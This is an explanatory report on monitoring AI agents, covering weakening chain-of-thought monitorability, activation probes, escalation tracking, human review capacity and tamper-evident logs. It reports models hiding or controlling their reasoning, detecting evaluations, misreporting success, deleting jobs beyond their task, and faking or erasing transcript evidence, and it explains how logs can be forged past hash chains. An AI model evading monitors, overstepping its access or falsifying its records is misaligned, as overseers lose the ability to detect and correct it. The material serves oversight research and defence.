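Monitors do much better when they can read an agent's reasoning. In OpenAI's system card, monitors that saw only actions and final outputs were substantially less informative than those that saw only the reasoning text or everything the agent wrote. The conference paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, which proposed this kind of evaluation, finds that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. In some of the tests, researchers add a hint to the model's input, and the monitor has to tell from the reasoning whether the model used it.

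This advantage disappears if a model can do the relevant thinking without writing it down. On 2 December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring work are weakening, and Taylor and colleagues found that some are weakening faster than expected. According to a Chinese news account of the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic has found a similar change in its Claude Mythos 5.2.

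Although a problem's difficulty is only a rough guide to what an agent could hide, many harmful decisions, such as whether to delete a failing test, take much less thought than a competition problem. An agent that makes such a decision without writing out its reasoning may leave only the action in its trace.

Reasoning text also becomes less useful if a model can control what it writes. The system card of March 2026 describes a test with more than 13,000 tasks, in which the model had to follow an instruction about its own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in only 0.3% of cases when the reasoning was 10,000 characters long. OpenAI saw this low rate as a good sign, and it supports what the company's researcher said about evasive agents. 凤凰网科技 reports that by December, AISI found that recent models could leave out specified content more reliably than earlier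 ones, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. In simulated tests, recent models were also more likely than earlier ones to evade a monitor that had access only to their actions.

In AISI's tests of controlled reasoning, models were told what to leave out of their reasoning, and AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. OpenAI's concern about Astra is also based largely on tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and OpenAI reports that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. The evidence therefore shows that models are becoming more able to avoid monitors, but it doesn't show that they are doing so more often.

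Models may still behave differently when they detect a monitor. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they learned that a monitor was reading it. Detection rates in planted tests could therefore be higher or lower than in ordinary work.

The causes suggest that the decline will continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, examines monitorability indirectly, through how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they control the reasoning they write. Models get better at unwritten reasoning as initial training improves their ability to predict text, and some changes to their architecture also help. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a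 model for successful outputs, can increase its control over the reasoning it writes, as can training on data generated by other models. The researchers call both measures imperfect but conclude that reasoning text will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. This can happen without any developer intending it, because the causes are ordinary ways of improving a model. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) gathers further evidence for the link with text prediction and asks all leading developers to publish their own figures on it.

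Developers may be able to slow or partly reverse the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to make its reasoning as informative as possible about its eventual output. The training uses no feedback from a monitor, so the model does not learn to evade a particular one. The method substantially restored the usefulness of reasoning text in models that researchers had deliberately degraded, and improved it in other models. These results do not establish whether the method can scale to the largest commercial models.

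AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. But a detection rate measured on one model may not hold for the next, so operators should repeat their planted tests whenever the agent's model changes. They should run the tests both with and without the reasoning text. The difference between the two detection rates shows how much the monitor depends on text that may become less informative.

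Customers have less information because they depend on what developers publish. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators, covering the quality of the reasoning text and how much it helps monitors. Its audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four.

### Monitors that inspect internal activity

A model has to compute its reasoning even if it doesn't write it down. As it processes text, it produces large arrays of numbers called activations, and researchers can train a small program called a probe to recognise patterns in them. They collect activations from examples where they already know the answer, such as cases where a model did or did not rely on a hint, and the probe learns to tell the two groups apart. It can then score new activations without reading the model's explanation.

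*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compared several monitors for detecting when a model relies on a hint. The researchers ran each question with and without the hint to establish whether it changed the answer. A probe on the model's activations at the answer performed most consistently across tasks, including when the model did its intermediate reasoning internally instead of in words. This suggests that the activations contain evidence of the hint even when the text does not. However, relying on a hint is much simpler than deceiving a user over a long run, and a probe trained to detect one may fail to detect the other.

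Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, has moved towards this kind of work. Lindsey says the team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work, but now prioritises research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' reasoning is becoming less readable. Another is that investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic already runs some production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

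Only someone with access to a model's internals can run a monitor that probes its activations. A company that uses the model through a provider's interface receives text, so it has to rely on the provider to run the probe and share the result. Ordinary traces do not contain activations either. A provider can usually recompute them later by running the same model over the same text, but only if it has kept that version of the model and the log holds the exact input and output of every call.

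A probe's score is also harder to review than a flag that cites events. It might show that the pattern associated with deception was strong at a certain step, but a reviewer can't check that by reading the step. The false-alarm arithmetic applies to probes too. A high score is therefore better used as a reason to examine the surrounding tool calls and results than as proof of misconduct.

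## Tracking escalations from first flag to closed case

In the example of the deleted accounts, the monitor's flag cites three events and rates the severity as high. Someone still has to check the flag, restore the accounts and remove the old note before it misleads another run. An escalation record covers each of these steps, so a reviewer can later see who handled the case, what they decided and whether the decision had any effect.

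### Four sources of escalation

An escalation passes a decision or a suspected problem to someone with more authority or expertise. It can begin in four ways:

- The agent asks for approval, a credential or a choice between approaches, and usually waits for the answer.
- The user objects by refusing an action, interrupting the run or complaining afterwards.
- A monitor flags the run.
- A member of staff reports a problem, often after noticing damage or hearing from someone outside the company.

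The user's answer settles most of an agent's questions, and the user interaction trace already records it. A question needs a separate case only when the user can't settle it, for example because they have no authority to approve deletions from production. Blocking a bad command also usually resolves the problem, but a case makes sense if the agent then tries to reach the same result another way.

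The source of an escalation affects how much time is left to prevent harm. An agent that asks permission has not yet acted, whereas a staff report often comes after the damage. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on that document, describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started sub-agents that ran without permission checks or automated monitoring, and one of them deleted many jobs, which is how staff learned of the problem. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

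### The states of an escalation record

A record for the deleted accounts might pass through six states:

| State | Fields it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | Case number; source; category and severity; identifiers of the run and events; times of the action and the flag | Case 88, from a monitor; action outside the user's request, high; cleanup-2, events 1, 6 and 7; deletion at 09:01:52, flag at 09:14 |
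| Acknowledged | Who or what first took up the case, and when | Duty reviewer, 09:31 |
| Assigned | Owner, their authority and a deadline | Head of the database team, who can suspend credentials; decide by 10:00 |
| Decided | Verdict, reasons, evidence read, and the person or program that decided | 09:52, after reading the full run: flag correct; suspend the credential, delete the note, restore the accounts |
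| Acted on | Each action, who took it and when, with proof from the affected system | Credential off at 09:55; note gone at 10:05; 214 accounts back at 11:40, by the database's own count |
| Closed | Outcome, who closed the case, related cases, and changes meant to prevent a repeat | Two days later: confirmed; approval prompts now name the database |

A reviewer can use the event identifiers to check the agent's own report, which mentioned only expired test accounts. If no trace exists, as with the deleted jobs, this should be noted in the record so that nobody later thinks a reviewer forgot to fill in the field.

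Software should record each change in a case's state as a new entry and keep the earlier entries. If a reviewer lowers the severity, the record contains both ratings, the reviewer's name and the reason. Several flags can belong to one case. If the same old note misleads an agent in 40 runs, opening 40 cases would fill the queue and make the common cause harder to find.

The record needs separate states for a decision and the action that follows, because a decision may change nothing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the agent remains free to proceed, from an effective gate, where the decision controls what can run next. In the example, the agent could keep using the credential after 09:52 until someone changed the setting. An agent's own report should not close a case either. In Jarmak's scheme, a worker's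 report can establish only that a result is ready for checking, and independent evidence must show that the work is complete.

Pistillo and colleagues cite OpenAI's timeline for a real case in which an agent reached an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take another 900 actions in those 2.5 hours.

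Some cases must go to someone with more authority than their first owner. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out a sequence for concerns that outside evaluators raise at an AI company. These go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body, and finally to a government body if the company has failed to deal with a serious concern. A company could use the same sequence for its own cases and record each handover as a new assignment.

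### Measuring the process

The timestamps give the delays from the agent's action to acknowledgement, decision and remedy. In the example, these are about 29 minutes, 50 minutes, and 2 hours 38 minutes. Delays should be measured from the action instead of the flag, because an agent can do more damage before the monitor flags the action.

Closing times calculated only from closed cases make a team look faster than it is. If reviewers close 90 of 100 cases within an hour and leave the other 10 untouched for a month, the median closing time is under an hour. Analysts should also report how many cases remain open and how old they are.

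Another useful measure is the share of cases closed without a person reading the run. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report separately the flags that AI agents resolve by themselves, broken down by monitoring layer. To calculate the share, companies have to record which person or program made each decision and what evidence they read, since a person may have accepted a model's summary without reading the run.

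The overturn rate measures how often a review reverses the original decision. Anthropic publishes a similar figure in its Transparency Hub, though for account bans rather than agent flags. Between January and June 2026, the company received about 398,000 appeals and granted about 42,000 of them, or 10.6%. This is not the share of all bans that were wrong, because many banned users never appeal and those who do are probably more likely to have a good case.

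Nobody appeals when a reviewer wrongly dismisses a flag, so the company has to arrange for dismissals to be reviewed again. If second reviewers reread 200 randomly chosen dismissals and reverse four, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 5%. The second reviewers should not see the first verdict, because they may follow it.

A repeat case has the same cause as one the company has already closed. If another run follows the old note a week after case 88, the remedy failed or never took effect. Counting repeats requires recording a more specific cause than the monitor's category, because "action outside the user's request" could cover dozens of unrelated faults.

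Escalations that should have happened but didn't are the hardest to count. One method compares two sources. Suppose monitors find 40 real cases in a month, staff report 10, and eight appear in both lists. The monitors found eight of the 10 cases that staff reported, so they may find about 80% of all cases. The estimated total is

40 × 10 / 8 = 50

Monitors and staff together found 42 different cases, and an estimated eight or so were missed by both. This estimate assumes that the two sources find cases independently. Both tend to find the conspicuous ones, so the estimate is usually too low. The monitor at OpenAI had flagged every case that OpenAI's employees reported, so the same estimate there would be zero missed cases, although OpenAI does not claim that none were missed.

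Anthropic has missed several escalations of this kind. The Office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted in a letter to the company that an incident from April 2026 went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic has since said that its first search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. These contained another incident, from January.

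A flag can also be lost before it becomes a case. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled both the blocking of dangerous requests and the logging of flags. From May 2025 to April 2026, no flagged contractor conversation reached a reviewer. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and, according to ai.rud.is, found no evidence of concerning misuse. These were conversations with people, not agent runs, but the same fault could affect an agent monitor. Operators can detect it by regularly sending a known test input through each source and checking that it opens a case.

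### Reviewer workload and filtering

The monitor in the earlier example raised 1,009 flags a day, nine of them correct. If each takes ten minutes to read, the daily work is

1,009 × 10 / 60 ≈ 168 hours

That would take 21 full-time reviewers, each working eight hours a day without a break. Agents also run at weekends, so a company whose reviewers work five days a week would need about 30. They would read for almost 19 hours to find each real case. Nearly everything they read would be harmless, as it was for the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands.

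The second monitor described earlier would leave about 18 flags a day, which one person could read in three hours. But the company would miss about one real case a day among the 991 flags that nobody opens.

Reviewers can audit the discarded flags, but reading 50 a day at random takes more than eight hours and gives only about a 5% chance of finding that day's missed case. Over 20 working days, the chance of finding at least one is about 64%. The audit could still be worthwhile if the second monitor makes the same mistake repeatedly, because finding one case might let engineers correct an error that could otherwise recur every day for a year.

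Filtering can also shorten what people read. In recursive summarisation, a model summarises each part of a long run and then summarises the summaries. In the example, a summary might read: "The test database timed out, so the agent found the expired accounts in db-2 and deleted them." This is close to what the log shows, but a reviewer would probably close the case because the summary omits that db-2 is the production database. Showing the cited events beside the summary would reduce this risk.

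A sudden increase in flags can also create a long backlog. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that a team that reads 50 runs a week would need 100 weeks to clear 5,000 flags from one incident. They accept that reviewers could work faster in an emergency, and grouping the flags by cause would also help. But the team would have to do this work while agents were still running.

### Anthropic's 100,000 flags a week

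Anthropic lists oversight of agents as one of three measurements that would help the public track AI development, along with the share of research that AI performs and the allocation of computing power. Pistillo and colleagues combine Anthropic's oversight figures with those in its August 2026 Risk Report. Roughly 100,000 flags a week come from Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and automated filtering and summarising reduce them to about 50 that people read, or one in 2,000. At ten minutes each, reading a week's flagged transcripts would require more than 400 full-time reviewers, and reading 50 takes about eight hours.

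The company's monitors do not cover all of its internal traffic. According to ai.rud.is, one monitor covers all the extended-thinking outputs of common agent software, but it receives only what the model wrote, not the prompt. A second monitor receives both and covers 25% of the consequential tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools, and about 0.02% of the rest.

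Pistillo and colleagues also quote Anthropic's admission that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps", so there is no good estimate of how many real cases are among the roughly 99,950 flagged transcripts that people do not read each week.

The figures could reflect efficient triage. Serious misconduct is rare, so most flags are probably false, and specialists who study 50 well-chosen runs may learn more than hundreds of tired reviewers would. Anthropic reports that reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, and within a few days early in a deployment. Reviews at that speed come too late to stop most runs, but they can reveal a pattern in time to correct it.

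Pistillo and colleagues instead see a loss of human oversight, because people receive only what a chain of models selects for them. Those models may share blind spots with the agents they check. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that Anthropic would notice if its models misbehaved badly. The models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during evaluations, and Anthropic noticed only when it conducted a review after OpenAI's disclosure.

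The known incidents are better evidence of poor coverage than of poor triage. ai.rud.is notes that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. The monitor had about a 1 in 500 chance of reading any given transcript, so most of the incident transcripts probably never reached the filter or the human reviewers. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic has extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. This should produce more flags, and unless people read more of them, the share they read will fall.

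The ratio of 50 to 100,000 doesn't show which interpretation is right. If the filter discards one real case a year, 50 may be plenty, but if it discards ten a day, people are missing most of the problem. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts provides a little evidence about a similar chain. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found all four known incidents, but that result is consistent with a detection rate as low as 47% at the 95% confidence level, and staff already knew what those incidents looked like.

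Better evidence would come from planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. Pistillo and colleagues propose this test and compare it with US airport security, where software adds fake weapons to screeners' live X-ray images. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has tested automated reviewers from Anthropic and OpenAI this way. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers who come next. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

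Outsiders could run such a test if they had enough access. Charnock and colleagues recommend that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and examine, among other things, whether staff escalate and review flags properly. In an early 2026 pilot, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

### The Alibaba experiment

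Human review also depends on when a case arrives and how much effort the reviewer puts in. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines both on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 647 customer service workers to two groups. For 17 days, 302 workers supervised an AI agent in chats about standard problems and handled all other chats themselves, while the other 345 worked without the agent. The study covers 680,676 chats and compares how each group's results changed from the two weeks before the experiment.

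In the standard chats, the agent reduced the average duration by about 15%, but customer ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who returned with the same problem within a week did not change significantly. In the chats that supervisors still handled alone, ratings rose by 0.09 points, perhaps because the supervisors had more attention to give.

An algorithm passed a chat to the supervisor if the problem was beyond the agent's abilities or the customer seemed frustrated. Supervisors could also take over on their own judgement. The researchers compared the agent's 11,069 chats with similar ones that workers in the other group had handled from the start:

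| Reason for escalation | Chats | Duration | Customers who returned | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm: problem beyond the agent | 4,879 | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm: frustrated customer | 954 | +50% | +6.0 percentage points | −0.93 |
| Supervisor's own judgement | 1,362 | +10% | −3.2 percentage points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No escalation | 3,874 | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

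The durations differ from those in the study's text, which reports logarithmic coefficients as percentages. A coefficient of 0.408, for example, means an increase of 50%, not 40.8%.

Supervisors could repair technical failures if they spent more time on them, but did much worse with frustrated customers, whom they usually reached later in the chat. After taking over, they sent these customers 8.9 messages on average, compared with about 10 in the other escalations, and took less initiative in finding a solution. The researchers suggest that supervisors put less effort into chats that already seemed hopeless, and conclude that earlier intervention helps.

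That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the experiment's main results because Alibaba randomised the workers, not the escalations. An algorithm that looks for frustrated customers selects people who might also have given a human worker a low rating, and matching chats on other characteristics may not remove this difference. Supervisors may also have stepped into the chats they thought they could save. Few customers left ratings, so the estimate for frustrated customers rests on only 446 rated chats.

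Pay may have mattered too. Workers earned a quality bonus on the chats they handled alone, but their pay for the standard chats depended only on volume, so a difficult escalation took more time without earning them more. A safety team that judges its reviewers by the number of cases they close would create a similar incentive.

The chats without any escalation also had low ratings, although customers were no more likely to return. The researchers think customers disliked how the agent communicated. Low-rated chats that nobody escalated would still be a good place for an analyst to start looking for missed escalations.

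### Whether agents report their own misconduct

If early escalation helps, the agent may be best placed to raise the first flag, because it can report a problem before anyone reads the run. A developer could give the agent a tool for opening a case when it has broken a rule or is about to. There is little published evidence on how reliably agents would use such a tool in long, real tasks.

In their ordinary answers, some of the coding agents in Zhang's study misreported their success, while the model in OpenAI's monitor tests sometimes admitted its misconduct.

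In late 2025, OpenAI tested a more direct channel by training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its answer, stating where it had failed to follow instructions. The training rewarded the confession only for honesty, so admitting a fault did not lower the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so the share of misbehaviour left unconfessed is higher. If the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have left 22% of its misbehaviour unconfessed. The model was also asked to confess, which is easier than deciding to open a case halfway through a task.

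An agent may also fail to report misconduct that it does not recognise. The letter from the Office of Representative Casar quotes Anthropic's account of an incident involving Claude Mythos 5. The model correctly worked out that publishing a software package would be an attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. If asked at that point whether it had broken any rule, it might sincerely answer no. A narrower question, such as whether it had published anything outside the test environment, would be more useful because reviewers could check the answer against the log.

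Operators can estimate how much to rely on self-reports by measuring the share of confirmed cases that the agent reported before anyone else did. They should be careful about using these reports in training, because a model that loses reward whenever it reports itself may learn to stop, just as models have learned to hide their reasoning about cheating when penalized.

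## Whether the record is true and complete

A reviewer can check an agent's confession against the log only if the log is right. In most systems, only the harness records the agent's actions, so the reviewer has to trust its log. In the log of the deleted accounts, for example, someone could edit event 7 afterwards so that it names the test database. The harness could also fail to record the deletion, or record a backup that never took place.

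A log has integrity if its entries have not changed since the harness wrote them. It is complete if it includes every relevant event, and true if every event it records happened. Most available technology protects integrity. To check completeness and truth, an auditor usually needs a separate record of the same actions, kept by a party outside the agent and its harness.

### Hash chains and checkpoints

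A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect later changes to its entries. Most such logs use a hash chain. Let H be the function that computes a text's hash, the fingerprint described earlier. For the functions in common use, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. Software computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the previous hash:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

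Here e(i) is entry number i, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Suppose the log has three entries about the deleted accounts, and someone changes the database named in entry 2. The hashes below are invented, and they are shortened because a real one often has 64 characters.

| i | Entry e(i) | Original h(i) | h(i) recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Found 214 accounts in production | 7c1a | 7c1a |
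| 2 | Deleted 214 accounts from production (changed to "from test") | 93e0 | b25f |
| 3 | Told the user that 214 test accounts were gone | 4d87 | e61c |

If the forger changes only the text of entry 2, a reader who recomputes its hash gets b25f, which doesn't match the 93e0 stored in the log. If the forger also replaces 93e0 with b25f, the mismatch moves to entry 3, because 4d87 depends on the old value. But the forger can replace 4d87 too. The chain is then consistent, and a reader can't detect the change from the log alone.

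Someone who had kept a copy of 4d87 would notice that the chain now ends in e61c. Another party has to hold this copy, called a checkpoint, so that the forger can't change it. A checkpoint also exposes a forger who cuts entries off the end, which otherwise leaves a shorter but valid chain. It doesn't protect entries written after it.

A digital signature shows that someone with the secret key approved a log entry, so it adds little if the agent can use the key. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes a design that keeps both the log store and the signing key out of reach of the agent's tools. Readers then have to trust the software that collects the log, but not the agent.

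To check one entry in a hash chain, an auditor needs the rest of the chain too. A Merkle tree avoids this. Software hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. A company can then prove that an entry belongs to a batch of 128 by supplying only the entry, seven other hashes and the root, and can keep the other 127 entries private.

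*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines these methods. For each action, the recorder stores the proposed call, any policy check or approval, what ran and what changed. It omits reasoning text because that text varies between models and a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. The recorder chains the entries, builds a Merkle tree from every 100 of them and hashes the root together with the result for the previous batch. It then publishes only the new 32-byte hash on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain, so no log content leaves the company. This step is called anchoring.

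Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds. At the assumed fees, anchoring 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on Ethereum itself but $2.30 on a network built on top of it. An agent that acts once a second fills a batch in 100 seconds, so someone who takes over the machine can rewrite up to about the last 100 seconds of the record without contradicting a published hash.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten positions. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the last event, because each entry in this design stores only its predecessor's hash. Adding Merkle roots exposed those too. Neither method exposed a fork, in which a company continues the same log in two ways and shows each version to a different person, because both versions have valid chains. Comparing the versions with the published hashes exposed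 every fork. The results for the chain alone apply only to tampering that leaves the later hashes unchanged. A forger who recomputed them all would have escaped detection, as in the example above.

Many companies don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. If two organisations already trust the same timestamping service, using it may be cheaper than using a blockchain. A public blockchain is most useful when the parties to a dispute never agreed on who would hold the checkpoint.

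### What a valid chain leaves open

Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, proposes a similar design but notes that anchoring shows only that a record existed in a certain form by a certain time. An attacker who controls the logging software can suppress the real message and anchor a harmless substitute. Brömme cites an investigation of a 2026 security incident that documented attempts by agents to fake, edit or delete transcript evidence.

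Logs also become incomplete by accident. In tests for *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), two programs writing to the same log at once lost 9.66% of the records without an error message, and eight lost 31.32%. A hash chain computed over the surviving entries would still verify. Nian and colleagues propose measuring an action coverage rate, the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. But nobody can calculate this rate from the record alone, because the total includes the missing actions.

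A record can also be false without anyone intending it. *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) reports that a program for starting test runs logged 48 completed runs within a minute when none had taken place. Another log named the wrong model provider. Both errors were discovered because a separate ledger recorded what happened inside each run, and the paper bases its analysis only on that ledger.

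Signed receipts can help detect one kind of false report, in which a model mentions a tool call that never happened. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a design in which the software that runs the tools signs a receipt for each call, with hashes of its input and output. The model has no access to the signing key, so it cannot produce a valid receipt for an invented call. But a fault in that software could still corrupt both the tool calls and their receipts.

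### The Hearsay study

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether someone who was not present at a run can check the harness's record of it. The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's own account of its conduct does not prove what it did.

An audit of 16 agent frameworks with public source code, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, found that none keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep a log that the framework itself writes and only adds to, and one of these logs has a checksum that the framework computes. The other 13 have no such log. A language model judged each framework and had to cite the file and line as evidence. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 and also found no framework that met the standard. Human reviewers checked other parts of the audit but not these judgements.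 The audit excluded products without public code, such as Claude Code.

Dai and colleagues tested whether a hash chain would help by adding one to aider, a coding harness, and making the harness falsify its record during runs. In 14 runs, the harness left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a claim that every test now passed, which the model never wrote. The chain verified in all 28 runs because it protects whatever the harness writes, true or false.

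Another coding harness, SWE-agent, lost records without any interference. It accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the records, across 19 of the runs. Of the missing calls, 21 came from replies with several calls, 14 contained an argument that SWE-agent does not accept, and two remain unexplained. A reader of these records would see an orderly run and could not tell what the model had first tried to do.

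Such faults were uncommon elsewhere. Among 365 unaltered records, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

They next tested whether a careful reader can notice a false record. Five coding harnesses had worked on 14 tasks, eight modelled on failures in real products and six from a standard collection of software bugs. The researchers copied 115 of the resulting records and removed, rewrote or added one item in each copy. Three models and 20 volunteers then judged the originals and the copies, without seeing both versions of the same record together:

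| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Volunteers, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found most of the alterations, but it also flagged two in five clean records as altered. Its detection rate was about 44 percentage points higher than its false-alarm rate, the same gap as Claude's, so it differed from Claude mainly in flagging records more readily.

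The alterations were hard to detect. When the researchers showed Claude both versions side by side, it picked the altered one 57.5% of the time, which is consistent with guessing. DeepSeek picked it 61% of the time, slightly better than chance.

With the record, the models named the fault in the code in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% from the final code alone. But they overstated how many of the passages they cited rested on something other than the agent's own words. Gemini put the share at 96% when it was 41%, and the other two models overstated theirs by 18 and 46 points. A monitor may therefore give the right diagnosis and still be wrong about how well the record supports it.

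### Comparing the record with a second one

Dai and colleagues then added a second record that the harness could not write to. A logging program between the harness and the model stored every request and reply, and other software recorded each process the agent started and each file it changed.

Simple software compared the two accounts. If a message appeared only in the ledger, the harness had omitted it. If a message appeared only in the harness's record, someone had invented or rewritten it. The software allowed for text that a harness legitimately adds, such as a notice that it did not run an action.

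| Runs tested | False entries or omissions reported | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| aider, made to write falsely | 28 of 28 | None |
| DeepSeek V4 in five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5 in three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 in the other two harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The GPT-5.5 results are the strongest evidence, because the researchers fixed every rule before those runs. For the DeepSeek runs, they wrote some of the allowances after reading the records. Without these later allowances, the software would have flagged 37 of the 115 clean records.

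The last column counts only records flagged for invented or rewritten text. The search for omissions also flagged 15 of the 84 clean records. Those flags were correct, because the 15 were SWE-agent records with missing tool calls. When the researchers compared 199 clean records with the ledger of a different task, the software flagged every one, so the rules were not loose enough to accept everything.

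Giving the model readers the ledger changed the rate at which they named the fault on the original runs by at most two points. The researchers did not ask them to use the ledger to look for alterations. Still, simple software is better suited than a reader to comparing two long records item by item, and its findings are easy to verify.

### Claims that evidence can settle

Before comparing records, an auditor needs to know exactly what they should establish. Zhao and colleagues imagine a firm that states: "a person approves every external email". The statement doesn't say which policy applies, what period it covers or which records would prove it. They call a claim auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

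1. The policy and its version.
2. The actions and the period covered.
3. The records needed, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one.
4. The rule for reaching a verdict.

Before accepting work, professional auditors confirm that the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable. The claim "our agent is safe" fails the same test, and this can be established before anyone reads a log.

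In the example, the firm narrows its statement to the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. Under this policy, each such email needs a grant, which is a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the agent sends the email. The agent writes its own log, the authorization server logs grants, and the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs deliveries.

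The auditor can reach one of three verdicts on the claim. It is contradicted if the records establish that at least one email broke the policy, and supported if they establish that every relevant email was recorded and complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. Nian and colleagues' verdicts, described earlier, apply to one action. A claim about a whole month is harder to support because the auditor also needs evidence that no email is missing from the records.

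### The external-email case

Zhao and colleagues take the March claim through five states of the evidence. They constructed the records for teaching and ran no agent.

| State | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which lets it email any address and includes an approval step | March claim undecidable |
| B | For one email, the server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway logged delivery at 10:02:15. The recipient and attachment hash match in all three records. | This email complied |
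| C | The agent's log shows a confirmation in its chat window, and the gateway shows that the email reached a press address. The server's log has no grant for it. | March claim contradicted |
| D | The agent's log names no grant for an email, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage | This email undecidable |
| E | The agent's signed, hash-chained log verifies and lists three emails. The gateway's log lists four. | Fourth email undecidable |

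In state A, the approval step shows how the firm set up the agent, but not what the agent sent. State B settles the question for only one email, so to support the whole claim, the auditor would have to match every other delivery in March to a grant.

The single email in state C is enough to contradict the claim if the server's log is complete for the period when a grant could have been issued. If the firm had lost part of that log, the missing part might have contained a valid grant, as in state D. The auditor should then report the lost log as a record-keeping fault, without accusing anyone of breaking P-7.

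The agent may have sent the fourth email in state E by a route that its log does not cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have sent it from the same account. The gateway could settle such cases in future by recording which program sent each email.

### Approvals as independent grants

State C depends on the difference between a confirmation and a grant. The agent's own interface wrote the confirmation, so the confirmation proves only that the interface logged a click under someone's account. The AIMS draft states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and requires software to bind them to a grant from the authorization server.

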